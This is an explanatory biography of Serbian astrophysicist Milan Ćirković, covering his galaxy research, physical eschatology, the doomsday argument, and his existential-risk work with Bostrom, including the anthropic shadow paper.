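# Milan Ćirković: the career and work of a Belgrade astrophysicist who wrote on existential risk

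## Who is Milan Ćirković, and what posts and training made up the career?

Milan M. Ćirković (born 1971) is a Serbian astrophysicist at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. He also writes on the philosophy of science, life elsewhere in the universe and how humanity might end. Outside astronomy he is probably best known for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford University Press anthology he edited with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It covers dangers that could do serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would survive them. The debating organisation Munk Debates mentions the book when introducing him in *Milan Cirkovic*, but calls him its author rather than an editor. "Anthropic Shadow" (2010), a paper he wrote with Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, explains why the record of past disasters may understate the danger of extinction.

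Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which ran at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024 and had Ćirković as a research associate. Astrobiology is the study of the origin, spread and future of life in the universe, and SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Physical eschatology uses ordinary physics to work out the far future of stars, galaxies, the universe and any life in it. An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because observers can only find themselves in places and histories that allow observers.

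Ćirković trained as a physicist, and his first journal papers, from 1997 to 1999, are mostly about gas in and around galaxies.

### Belgrade and Stony Brook

Ćirković's *Curriculum Vitae of Milan M. Ćirković* (2013) lists a B.Sc. in theoretical physics from the University of Belgrade (1994), an M.Sc. in Earth and space sciences from the State University of New York at Stony Brook (1995) and a Ph.D. in physics from Stony Brook (2000).

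The Belgrade thesis, which Fedor Herbut and Milan Vujičić supervised, dealt with "temporal non-locality" in an experiment that the physicist James Franson had proposed. In it, the two photons of a pair go through separate devices, each with a short and a long path. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations between their arrivals that are hard to reconcile with the pair having left its source at one definite moment. Ćirković went on to study galaxies, but his speaker biography on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* page lists the nature of physical time, and its relation to complexity and entropy, as the theme that unites his fields. In January 2000, five months before the doctorate, he also finished a thesis for the Alternative Academic Network in Belgrade. It covered stationary cosmologies (models of a universe that looks the same at all times) and the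 anthropic principle (the idea that our own existence restricts what we can expect to observe).

Ćirković wrote his doctoral dissertation, *Gaseous Galactic Haloes and Lyα Absorption Line Systems*, under Peter Stephens and Philip Solomon. Light from a quasar, the very bright core of a distant galaxy, travels for billions of years before it reaches a telescope. Any cloud of hydrogen on the way, even one that emits no light, absorbs a narrow slice of the quasar's light at a known ultraviolet wavelength, 121.6 nanometres, called Lyman-alpha (Lyα). The expansion of the universe stretches the light as it travels, so clouds at different distances leave dark lines at different places in the spectrum. Astronomers call this collection of lines the Lyα forest. The position of a line shows how far away the cloud is, and its strength shows how much neutral hydrogen the light passed through.

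Turning this into a mass is harder, because most of the gas is ionised and ionised hydrogen leaves no Lyα line. The standard sum looks like this:

Ω(Lyα) = (μ m_H H₀ / c ρ_crit) × ∫ (N / x) f(N) dN

Here N is the amount of neutral hydrogen along a line of sight through a cloud, f(N) is how common such clouds are, and x is the fraction of the gas that is neutral. The factor in front (particle mass, Hubble constant, speed of light, critical density) converts the total into a share of the density of the universe. The result is uncertain because x depends on a background of ultraviolet light that astronomers in the 1990s knew only roughly. If only one atom in ten thousand is neutral, the true mass is ten thousand times the mass measured from the spectral lines.

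Another question was where the clouds are. John Bahcall and Lyman Spitzer had suggested in 1969 that ordinary galaxies have very large envelopes of gas, or haloes, which cause many of the lines. Measurements in the 1990s tied a large part of the nearby forest to luminous galaxies, with gas as far out as 300 kiloparsecs, about a million light years. The dissertation belongs to that line of work. *Simulating the Gaseous Halos of Galaxies* (2008) later started from the same idea. It presents two computer simulations of cool gas falling into galaxies, and says the observations suggest that a significant fraction of ordinary matter may lie in such haloes.

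### A paper on missing matter

Samurović, Ćirković and Milošević-Zdjelar's 1999 paper *Flattened Galactic Haloes and Baryonic Dark Matter* shows how this worked in practice. Baryonic matter is ordinary matter, made of protons and neutrons. Nuclear reactions in the first minutes after the Big Bang fix how much of it there should be, and the visible stars and gas account for much less. With the Hubble constant used for most of its calculations, the paper's formulas give about 0.4 per cent of the critical density (the density that would make space flat) for the visible part and about 2.5 per cent for the minimum that the Big Bang allows.

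Massive compact halo objects (MACHOs), dark bodies such as dim or dead stars in the outskirts of the Milky Way, might account for some of the gap. When a MACHO drifts in front of a more distant star, it bends the star's light and makes the star look brighter for a while. Survey teams were watching for this in the Magellanic Clouds, two small neighbouring galaxies, and used their counts to calculate an "optical depth", roughly the chance that a lensing object lies in front of a given star at a given moment.

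The expected optical depth depends on the shape of the halo. Samurović and colleagues computed it for shapes ranging from a sphere (thickness equal to width, q = 1) to a thin pancake (q = 0.2). Toward the Large Magellanic Cloud, a halo with q = 0.5 gave about 3 in ten million, close to the 2.9 in ten million measured from eight events. Across all the targets, values of q between 0.2 and 0.6 agreed best with the measurements. They settled on about 0.6, and counts of halo stars also supported this value. A flattened halo holds less mass than a round one, so it leaves room under the Big Bang limit for the gas of the Lyα forest.

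The evidence for 0.6 is weaker than the paper suggests. According to the paper, both the sphere and the pancake "can be ruled out with high significance", though the abstract mentions only "several difficulties" for both extremes. But the paper's table of average depths toward the Large Magellanic Cloud runs from 3.9 in ten million for the pancake to 4.2 for the sphere, all within the measured range of 2.0 to 4.3. Another team, EROS, had measured only 0.8. The more durable part of the paper is its accounting, in which any mass assigned to dark stars has to come out of the same fixed total as the gas.

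### Posts and titles

Ćirković worked at Stony Brook as a teaching assistant from August 1994 to January 1996 and as a research assistant from February 1996 to May 1998. In two of his four teaching semesters he assisted with the course Search for Life in the Universe, the earliest sign of astrobiology in the record. In February 1997 he also began working at the Belgrade Observatory, which dates from 1887 and is by its own account (Astronomical Observatory, *Profile*) the oldest astronomical research institute in Serbia. The two posts overlapped for more than a year, and he finished his doctorate while in Belgrade. In September 2003 he added a teaching post in physics at the University of Novi Sad, whose press published his short Serbian textbook on extragalactic astronomy in 2008.

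Sources give different titles for Ćirković's posts. His *Curriculum Vitae of Milan M. Ćirković* (2004) lists lower ranks than his 2013 CV. The French national library (BnF) author record, *Notice de personne*, and his home page, *Web Corner of Milan M. Ćirković*, date from between the two CVs. The Center for the Study of Bioethics in Belgrade, of which he is a member, published a later biography, *Milan M. Ćirković* (2018). The Astronomical Observatory also names him on an undated project page.

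| Source | Title at the Observatory | Title at Novi Sad |
|---|---|---|
| Ćirković, CV of February 2004 | Research Associate, from February 1997 | Assistant Professor, from September 2003 |
| BnF, for 2008 | research associate | none given |
| Ćirković, home page of March 2010 | Senior Research Associate | Associate Professor |
| Ćirković, CV of June 2013 | Research Professor, from July 2004 | Associate Professor, from September 2003 |
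| Center for the Study of Bioethics, 2018 | Research Professor | none given |
| Astronomical Observatory, undated | principal research fellow | none given |

The two CVs give the same starting month for Ćirković's post at Novi Sad, but it is an assistant professorship in one and an associate professorship in the other. Most likely, in 2013 he wrote his newest title against an older starting date. If he did the same for the Observatory, July 2004 was a promotion to some middle rank and the research professorship came later, perhaps between 2010 and 2013. That is a guess, and the home page is weak evidence for it, since in March 2010 it still listed a book as due in June 2008. The conference biography from Oxford adds to the confusion by giving his title at Novi Sad as "Professor of Cosmology".

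His current title appears as both "research professor" and "principal research fellow", which are probably two English translations of the same senior Serbian rank. The Observatory's own wording is more reliable. The Bioethics biography still listed his FHI affiliation after a November 2024 edit, although the institute had already closed. The biography no longer mentions Novi Sad.

Ćirković is still publishing. eNauka, the Serbian government's research portal, lists 190 items under his name, the newest from 2025. The 2025 items include a joint article on which kinds of simulated galaxies suit life, a philosophical article on anthropic thinking and a second book of Serbian essays on science and science fiction. In 2024 he published an article on reducing civilisation's vulnerabilities and another, with Slobodan Perović, on a "speculative turn" in science.

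Ćirković has continued to study galaxies, though they have moved down the list of research interests. Astrophysical cosmology comes first in the 2004 CV. By 2013 astrobiology comes first, and the old heading "Physical eschatology" has become "Risk analysis and future studies". Ćirković led a state-funded project on the gas and stars of galaxies, planned for 2006 to 2010 with nine co-investigators, and then handed it to Srdjan Samurović, the first author of the 1999 paper. Ćirković wrote on the home page that the handover would leave "much more time to devote to research and other fun and games". The two kept working together, and eNauka lists a joint 2021 conference paper on modelling nearby galaxies.

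### Astronomy at home

Ćirković disliked administration but did a fair amount of it. He was secretary of the newly re-formed Serbian Astronomical Society and then its president from 2002 to 2005, and he sat on the Observatory's governing board from 2005 to 2009. He helped organise an International Astronomical Union colloquium in Belgrade in 2004. He describes himself as the main author of BELISSIMA, a project for which the Observatory won European Commission money in 2010, and as leader of one of its work packages.

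Much of Ćirković's other work was teaching outside the university. At the Petnica Science Center, which runs extracurricular courses for young people talented in science, he supervised student projects in theoretical astrophysics. In April 2009 he organised an advanced seminar there called "Time and Tenses", and three similar seminars followed by the end of 2010. He also taught at the Belgrade Planetarium and gave more than a hundred popular talks between 1996 and 2003.

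He also co-translated Edward Radzinsky's biography of Stalin and translated an essay by Stanislaw Lem on cosmology and science fiction. The other three translations in his CVs are of popular science books by physicists. Paul Davies's *The Last Three Minutes*, on how the universe might end, came out in Serbian in 2000, and Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* followed around the start of 2004. In February 2004, Ćirković expected Richard Feynman's *QED* to come out by the end of that year, but it appeared in January 2012.

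Ćirković's 2013 CV lists 91 journal papers and 69 popular articles and interviews, a high proportion of popular work for a working astrophysicist. Most of his early popular pieces appeared in the astronomy magazine *Vasiona* and covered quasars, deuterium and the steady-state theory. Later ones appeared in the daily press and in the Serbian *Playboy*, where he wrote about supervolcanoes. The weekly *Vreme* ran his piece "The Shadow of Extinction" as early as August 2003, and in 2005 he wrote a polemic on why NASA should be abolished. He also made eight episodes of a science series for the Belgrade station Studio B, wrote a book of 609 astronomy questions and answers with two co-authors, and co-founded the Serbian Society for Science Fiction.

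Ćirković wrote about the conditions of doing science in Serbia only in asides. In the acknowledgements of *Permanence*, a 2005 essay about a science-fiction novel's explanation for the absence of aliens, he thanks KoBSON, a consortium through which Serbian libraries jointly buy access to journals, for helping to overcome "the gap in obtaining the scientific literature during the tragic 1990s". On his home page he called KoBSON "one of the best things which happened in local science in decades". He had spent the mid-1990s at an American university, so the gap probably affected his own work most after he returned to Belgrade.

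## How did an astronomer come to write about human extinction?

Ćirković's work on human extinction grew out of his doctoral research on the hydrogen gas around galaxies. New stars can form from this gas, so the amount of it affects how long galaxies can keep making stars, and therefore how long new places for life can appear. Between 1999 and 2004 he went on to ask whether intelligence could last forever, what humanity loses by staying on Earth, and what might kill it first.

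The order of the papers is clear, but Ćirković does not explain in them why he changed direction. The theme of time and entropy in his biographies, including the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Milan M. Ćirković*, comes closest to explaining it. That theme fits his work on dying galaxies better than his work on nuclear war and laboratory accidents, where Nick Bostrom's influence is easier to see.

### How long will galaxies make stars?

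Ćirković took up the question in *The future of galaxies and the fate of intelligent life* (1999), a year before he finished his doctorate. He returned to it in an invited lecture, *Duration of the Stelliferous Epoch* (2003). The stelliferous epoch is the period, still under way, in which galaxies turn gas into new stars. Once it ends, life that needs a planet and a sun can no longer arise, so the epoch's length sets the latest date at which observers like us could appear.

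A simple estimate assumes that a galaxy uses up its gas at a rate proportional to what is left. For the Milky Way the rate is about a billionth of the gas per year, so the supply should last roughly a billion years. That is suspiciously short for a galaxy around ten times that age. But dying stars give some of their gas back, and the formula allows for this:

τ = ln(M₀ / M_f) / [p(1 − r)]

Here τ is the time left, p the yearly rate, r the fraction of gas that stars return, M₀ the gas at the start and M_f the amount at which star formation stops. With the lecture's values (p of one per billion years, r of 0.42), the gas falls to a tenth in about 4 billion years. Ćirković also quotes a longer range, 120 to 350 billion years, from the astrophysicists Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin. With his own values, the formula would give only about 40 billion years even if the gas fell by a factor of ten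 billion.

Ćirković added the halo gas from his thesis. If it keeps falling into the disc, the galaxy has more gas to form stars than astronomers see there today. He wrote down equations for a constant inflow, for one that peaks and fades, and for an exponential one, but left the detailed results to later work. Star formation also seems to stop once the gas gets thinner than about six solar masses per square parsec, which would shorten the epoch. So the lecture gives a reason to expect a longer future but no estimate of how much longer, and he called the picture "admittedly highly speculative".

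He ended with intelligent life, which is unusual in a lecture on star formation. Other forms of life will almost certainly die out sooner, for instance when their suns age, but intelligent beings could deliberately manage a galaxy's resources. The physicist Freeman Dyson had argued in 1979 that any detailed forecast of the far future has to allow for what living and thinking beings might do to it. Ćirković cited this argument repeatedly over the next few years.

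In 2003 he also published *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated guide to about two hundred books and papers. The astronomer Martin Rees had brought the word "eschatology" into astrophysics in 1969, and Adams and Laughlin named the field in 1997. Ćirković defended the field by arguing that the laws of physics hardly distinguish past from future, so predicting the universe's future should be as respectable as reconstructing its history.

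Some of the predictions concern the very distant future. A black hole with the mass of the Sun should take about 10⁶⁵ years to evaporate. Nearer events can be harder to predict. Whether the dying Sun vaporises the Earth, for example, depends on changes of one per cent or less in the Sun's radius. Not everyone took the subject seriously. Ćirković ended the guide by quoting an anonymous referee who had rejected one of his manuscripts in 2001: "What in the world is physical eschatology?"

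Human extinction is a marginal topic in this literature. The list includes Paul Davies's book on the end of the universe, which Ćirković translated in 2000, and papers on whether a particle accelerator could trigger "vacuum decay", a collapse of empty space into a lower energy state that would destroy everything it reached. Ćirković thought even an exceedingly small chance of that deserved close scrutiny because of the scale of the damage. He later reasoned the same way about other risks.

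### Could intelligence last for ever?

Ćirković was already working with Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, in 1999. *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis* (2000) starts from a principle that John Barrow and Frank Tipler put forward in 1986, which holds that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out. Ćirković and Bostrom dropped the claim that it must arise and kept the rest as a hypothesis that astronomy could refute. They also asked about the survival of a single intelligent species, which is a stronger requirement than intelligent life always existing somewhere.

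In 1998, astronomers observing distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, as it would if empty space had an energy of its own, the cosmological constant. At its measured strength, this energy makes up about 70 per cent of the universe's total, and the expansion began to accelerate 2 to 4 billion years ago. Distant galaxies are now passing beyond a horizon that no signal can ever cross. The usable energy left inside that horizon is finite and will run down as entropy increases, so intelligence cannot last for ever in a universe like this one.

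The only escape Ćirković and Bostrom could find was for a civilisation to move to a younger region of the universe. Some theories of the early universe imply a huge number of separate regions, and a civilisation might conceivably travel between them, perhaps through a wormhole. But then somebody from an older region should have arrived here already, which is Fermi's paradox on a larger scale. They answered that new regions might form faster than civilisations can settle them, leaving most regions empty. The hypothesis could then still be true, but only by relying on physics for which nobody had evidence, and they conceded that the puzzle made the hypothesis less probable.

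### The doomsday argument

Their next joint paper was about probability. The doomsday argument is an attempt to predict human extinction using only a person's place in the order of human births. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to publish it, in 1989. Ćirković explains it with two urns in *Human Extinction Risks in the Cosmological and Astrobiological Contexts*, the synopsis of a talk he gave in 2004. He used nearly the same paragraph in the guide to physical eschatology.

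One urn holds ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards, and you do not know which is which. You draw a ball from the left urn and get number 7. The chance of that is one in ten if the urn holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million. If you started at even odds, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(ten balls | number 7) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.99999

The same reasoning can be applied to people instead of balls. You are roughly the sixty-billionth human. Suppose that either 100 billion people will ever live, because humanity dies out soon, or 10¹⁸ will, because it spreads through the Galaxy. Your birth rank is ten million times more likely under the first theory. Someone who initially gave early extinction one chance in a thousand would end up about 99.99 per cent sure of it.

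The step from balls to people needs a premise, which Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption: you should reason as if you were a random draw from all observers of your kind. One way to block the conclusion is to add the self-indication assumption, on which the mere fact that you exist is evidence that there are many observers. A theory with N observers then gains a factor of N because you exist and loses the same factor because of your birth rank:

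new probability ∝ prior × N × (1/N) = prior

The two effects cancel exactly, and the risk of extinction goes back to whatever the ordinary evidence suggests.

The physicist Ken Olum defended this way out in 2002. Ćirković had already examined the idea on his own in *Is Many Likelier than Few* and found no compelling reason to accept it. He and Bostrom replied to Olum in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003) with a thought experiment about a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have narrowed their search to two theories of the universe, equally good in every other way, and one of them implies a trillion times more observers. When they are about to run an experiment to decide between the two, the philosopher tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times likelier. Bostrom and Ćirković thought this came close to proving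 that the self-indication assumption is absurd.

Olum accepted that the philosopher would be right if the two theories were equally likely to begin with, but he suggested that they might not be. If a stranger promises you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you refuse. You would also refuse if he promised ten million, so your trust must shrink as the promise grows. Perhaps a theory should likewise lose credibility in proportion to the size of the universe it describes.

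Bostrom and Ćirković answered that cosmologists do not reason this way and have no objection to enormous universes. They then changed the example so that both theories describe a universe of the same size, with observers packed a trillion times more densely in one, so a penalty on size no longer helps. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand on the crowded universe and loses when a test favours the other theory. The test has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, but he gave the other theory only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, so he remains almost certain that the universe is crowded and bets again. Olum could penalise theories for their number of observers instead, but that would cancel the self-indication assumption and bring back the doomsday argument.

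This is a good reply to Olum's defence, but it is less decisive against the assumption itself, which still has supporters willing to side with the philosopher. The reply also relies mostly on Bostrom's 2002 book *Anthropic Bias* for a positive account. In that book, the group you treat yourself as randomly drawn from can change with what you know at a given moment. The doomsday argument then depends on a choice of group that a reasonable person may reject.

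Ćirković began writing about human extinction because of the doomsday argument, although he did not think it proved that extinction was near.

### The price of waiting

Nothing in this work called for action until Ćirković published *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002) in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome basic human limits. The journal had already published Bostrom's paper on existential risks. In his paper, Ćirković thanked Bostrom for discussions of the manuscript.

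He assumed that a civilisation wants as much conscious experience as possible over its whole history. To measure this he borrowed Bostrom's "observer-moment", a short stretch of one observer's experience, so that someone who lives a thousand years counts for more than someone who lives thirty. The total is

Θ = ∫ N(t) σ(t) dt

where N is the number of observers at a given time and σ is how many observer-moments each has per unit of time.

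Ćirković then told a story about a civilisation whose astronomers believe that their universe contains only matter. In such a universe they can keep reaching more energy for ever, so nobody sees any need to hurry. Then they discover a cosmological constant, which is putting much of the universe out of their reach. The energy they can collect is now finite, and every delay makes it smaller. They also cannot make it last for ever by growing colder and thinking more slowly, as Dyson had hoped life could, because a cosmological constant sets a lowest temperature, around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Ćirković pointed out that human astronomers were living through much the same discovery.

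Ćirković, in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the expanded version of the paper, put a number on the delay:

1. The Local Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, shines with the light of at least 10¹² suns.
2. At the present temperature of space, 2.73 kelvin, the energy it radiates in a century could pay for processing about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits of information.
3. If a civilisation could use a tenth of that energy, it would get 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits.
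4. Divided by 10²³ bits per human being, a figure from Dyson, this comes to about 5 × 10⁴⁶ lifetimes lost for each century of delay.

The last step looks wrong, because Dyson's 10²³ bits is roughly what a person uses up in one second of consciousness. A body giving off 200 watts at room temperature produces about that much entropy every second. So Ćirković seems to have counted seconds of life as whole lives, and the loss should be nearer 10³⁷ lives per century. The estimate also assumes that humanity is the first technological civilisation in the supercluster and will eventually settle all of it. He admitted that any such estimate was on the "very fringe" of scientific speculation.

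Ćirković added existential risk to the calculation by multiplying the quantity inside the integral by a "risk function". He argued that the danger is greatest early on, since a civilisation that has not spread through space is easier to destroy, and so the loss from waiting is larger than in the basic sum. He concluded that humanity might already have lost a substantial part of its possible future by approaching space too cautiously.

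Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) opens with Ćirković's estimate, rounded to at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but draws a different lesson from it. Bostrom objects that the estimate is meant as a lower bound but assumes that all the lost entropy could be put to use. This is slightly unfair, because Ćirković assumed a tenth, but Bostrom was right that nobody knew of a technology that came close. He based his own estimate on computing power. If 10¹³ stars each power 10⁴² operations per second, and one human brain takes 10¹⁷, the result is 10³⁸ lives per century, not far from the corrected version of Ćirković's calculation. Counting only biological humans, he still got more than ten trillion lives lost for every second of delay.

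For a utilitarian who wants the most well-being overall, preventing extinction matters much more than settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible future well-being, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom estimates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

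Ćirković and Bostrom both assume that more worthwhile lives are better, and they differ mainly on a question of fact. If settling other worlds makes extinction less likely, as Ćirković thought, starting early also makes humanity safer. If the technology needed for it is dangerous, hurrying could cause extinction. Neither tried to measure which effect is larger. Bostrom's comparison still holds up better, because it depends very little on the exact number of lives.

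### A quarrel about aliens

A year after the forecast, in *On the Importance of SETI for Transhumanism*, Ćirković (2003) called Bostrom's existential-risk paper "otherwise brilliant" but attacked its claims about extraterrestrials. Bostrom had written that humanity was very unlikely to meet any soon, and that finding even traces of life on another planet would be bad news.

Under the economist Robin Hanson's idea of the "Great Filter", evidence that life is common would be bad news for humanity. Nobody seems to have spread through the Galaxy, so at least one step between dead matter and a space-faring civilisation must be extremely improbable. If that step is the origin of life, humanity is already past it. But if life turns out to be common, the improbable step is more likely to come later, and it may still lie ahead.

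Ćirković objected that this made astrobiology the only science whose successes nobody should want. He also thought we did not have to choose between hoping for aliens and hoping for humanity. Bursts of gamma rays from exploding or merging stars may have repeatedly reset complex life across the Galaxy until fairly recently. In that case other civilisations could be about as young as ours, and we could infer little about our own chances from the silence. He saw practical benefits in looking for them too. Finding an older civilisation would show that a species can survive its own technology, and if it were a rival for the Galaxy's resources, it would be better to know early.

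Bostrom and Ćirković were partly talking about different things. Bostrom worried about finding life that had not developed far, such as fossils or simple animals, while Ćirković hoped for a civilisation that had survived. Both could be right. The gamma-ray model also weakens Bostrom's worry without removing it, because anyone unsure of the model should still be somewhat alarmed by animals on another planet. Ćirković claimed only that the case for extraterrestrials was "completely open". He complained that a survey of existential risks should not leave loose ends.

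### Budapest, March 2004

*Ways of World-Ending* was a workshop of three talks on existential risks, held at the Central European University in Budapest on the afternoon of 26 March 2004. A doctoral student in philosophy organised it. Ćirković gave the opening address and later commented on a paper about the doomsday argument and the idea that we live in a computer simulation.

In the synopsis, Ćirković first gives Bostrom's way of sorting the risks, which goes by how badly and how quickly the future is lost. Then he adds a simpler one that goes by cause:

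| Class | Ćirković's examples |
|---|---|
| Natural | asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, new diseases, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts |
| Human-made | nuclear war, biological accidents, nanotechnology, misuse of artificial intelligence |
| Hybrid | ecological disasters such as a runaway greenhouse effect, conflict with extraterrestrials, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in |

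Artificial intelligence gets very little space. It appears in one line of a list, as "abuse (intentional or not)", the same wording used for biotechnology and nanotechnology. Ćirković also planned to compare it with extraterrestrial intelligence, and he recommended a Vernor Vinge novel about the use and abuse of AI.

He gave far more attention to natural risks, and here he still sounds like an astronomer. He recognised the unexplained picture on the paperback cover of Leslie's *The End of the World* as a radio image of the remains of an exploded star. He found it ironic that most readers would miss this, because he considered cosmic explosions among the most underestimated natural dangers. He also suggested that one existential risk might already have come true, when the Toba volcano in Indonesia erupted about 75,000 years ago and, on one disputed theory, left few humans alive. By Bostrom's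 definition that was only a near miss, since humanity recovered.

Ćirković complained that standard risk analysis is "painfully inadequate" for dangers of this size. He gave the example of Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who reputedly said that an experiment was worth doing if the risk of global disaster was below five in a million. (The better-known version says three in a million.) Ćirković objected that Compton never explained the figure. With the six billion people alive in 2004, a risk of five in a million means an average loss of 30,000 lives, which is already a lot for one experiment. If future generations also count, and are as numerous as the forecasts suggest they could be, hardly any risk would be small enough. Ćirković asked whether they should count but did not answer. He wrote that academics had left most of these questions untouched.

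## What came of the work with the Future of Humanity Institute?

The best-known results of Ćirković's work with people at the Future of Humanity Institute are a book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and an argument that the Earth's history makes the planet look safer than it is. The book helped to found the study of such risks. The argument is probably wrong in its original form, though part of it may be salvageable. A later joint paper, on aliens who are waiting for the universe to cool, has problems with its thermodynamics.

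### The Oxford title

The collaboration began before the institute existed. Ćirković had been working with Bostrom since 1999, and in a 2005 paper he thanked Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at FHI, for a suggestion made in Novi Sad in July 2003. Ćirković's CV of February 2004 lists a joint paper with Sandberg as in preparation.

The date when Ćirković became a research associate is less clear. The Future of Humanity Institute introduced him at its 2008 conference with only his Serbian posts. In a 2010 paper he gave Belgrade as his sole address and thanked FHI for its "kind hospitality", as a visitor would. The job table in his June 2013 CV has no Oxford entry. By May 2017 he was listing both addresses on a paper, with Oxford first. He therefore probably received the title between 2013 and 2017, unless he had it earlier and left it off the CV because it was unpaid.

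In his history of FHI, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) calls Ćirković a "long-time FHI associate". The association seems to have meant visits, workshops and joint papers, and nothing in the record suggests a salary or fixed duties. Sandberg also mentions Robin Hanson, another research associate with a job elsewhere. In its first years FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom and relied on a wide network of outsiders.

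FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Sandberg, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg admits that his account is not unbiased. Ćirković lost an affiliation, but his job in Belgrade did not depend on it.

### *Global Catastrophic Risks*

The anthology has 554 pages and, according to the Oxford Martin School's announcement, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), 25 expert contributors. Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) wrote the 29-page *Introduction*. They set the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, as Baum (2009) reports in a review for *Risk Analysis*. That is far below extinction, and a world war or the 1918 influenza would count.

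The book sorts the dangers into risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. Unlike Ćirković's Budapest list, it divides human-made risks by intention, so nuclear war is under hostile acts, while artificial intelligence and infectious disease are under unintended consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, wrote the chapter on AI, which had one line in the Budapest list. Other chapters cover asteroids, supervolcanoes, nanotechnology, totalitarianism, social collapse and the biases that distort people's judgement of risk. Ćirković's own chapter is about observation selection effects.

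FHI held a conference and workshops on the same subject in Oxford in 2008, and Yudkowsky was among the conference speakers. Sandberg, who is not a neutral judge, counts the book and the conference among the institute's key early achievements because they brought together people who had been studying separate dangers. A biography of Ćirković at the Center for the Study of Bioethics says *Science* and *Nature* reviewed the book favourably.

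Also in 2008, Ćirković, Sandberg and Jason Matheny published a short article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?". Matheny later commented on a draft of the paper that made Ćirković known in this field.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom published the paper *Anthropic Shadow* in 2010. Ćirković had published some of its groundwork alone in 2007, in an article on evolutionary catastrophes.

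Scientists usually estimate the danger from asteroids or volcanoes by counting past events. But nobody can find, in their own planet's past, a disaster that prevented them from existing. If a thousand planets like the Earth each had an even chance of an enormous eruption in a given period, about 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and if intelligent life survived one time in ten, 50 of them would still have observers. So 550 planets would have somebody to study the rocks, and only 50 of those, one in eleven, would have an eruption to find.

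In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(disaster in our past | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1 this is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. The true chance is 5.5 times higher. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

For rare events it approaches 1/Q, which is 10 in this example. It grows without limit as Q goes to zero, and they concluded that for disasters nobody could survive "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

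The name comes from a diagram of past disasters by date and severity. The corner for events both recent and very severe must be empty, whatever the real danger, because such events would have left nobody to draw the diagram. The record of real impact craters has a similar gap. We could not find that a 100-kilometre object had hit the Earth in the last million years, so the lack of such a finding does not prove that these objects are rare.

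According to the paper, the bias affects hazards that could have destroyed us or our ancestors, whose frequency is uncertain, and for which most of the evidence comes from the Earth itself. It lists four:

- asteroid and comet impacts
- supervolcanic eruptions
- supernovae and gamma-ray bursts
- extremely strong solar flares

Evidence from beyond the Earth reduces the bias. Astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids directly and count exploding stars in other galaxies. The Moon keeps its craters better than the Earth does, but in 2010 it was not feasible to date large numbers of them precisely, and most of the large craters come from an unusual bombardment about 4 billion years ago. Supervolcanoes, the paper's best example of a disaster on the Earth itself, have no such outside check. The Toba eruption may have left only about a thousand people alive.

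Most human-made dangers have no long record to distort. The exception is vacuum decay, a feared side effect of particle accelerators. In 1983 Martin Rees and the physicist Piet Hut argued against this fear on the grounds that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years with more energy than any accelerator could reach, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues objected that we could not have observed any other outcome. They saw the same mistake in the safety study for the Large Hadron Collider.

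### Has the shadow been dispelled?

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record is a fair guide. He accepts the calculation that leads to 5.5. If we knew that eruptions had an even chance of happening in each period, we should expect to find traces of one in only about one period in eleven. But we have to infer that chance from the traces. Life's long survival is then also evidence against frequent deadly eruptions, because life seldom lasts on a planet that has them.

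The effect is easy to check with made-up numbers. Suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, that life survives one eruption in ten, and that the true chance of an eruption in any period is either one in two or one in eleven.

| | One in two | One in eleven | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | the lower, by 280 to 1 |
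| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | the higher, by 4 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | the lower, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. This effect is real, but the effect in the first row far outweighs it, so the best estimate ends up close to what the geological record shows. Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, like trusting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

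The more general model in the 2010 paper actually supports him. It has N periods, a chance α of disaster in each, and a chance β that a disaster is lethal. The probability of surviving with k disasters on record is:

P(k, survival) = C(N, k) α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

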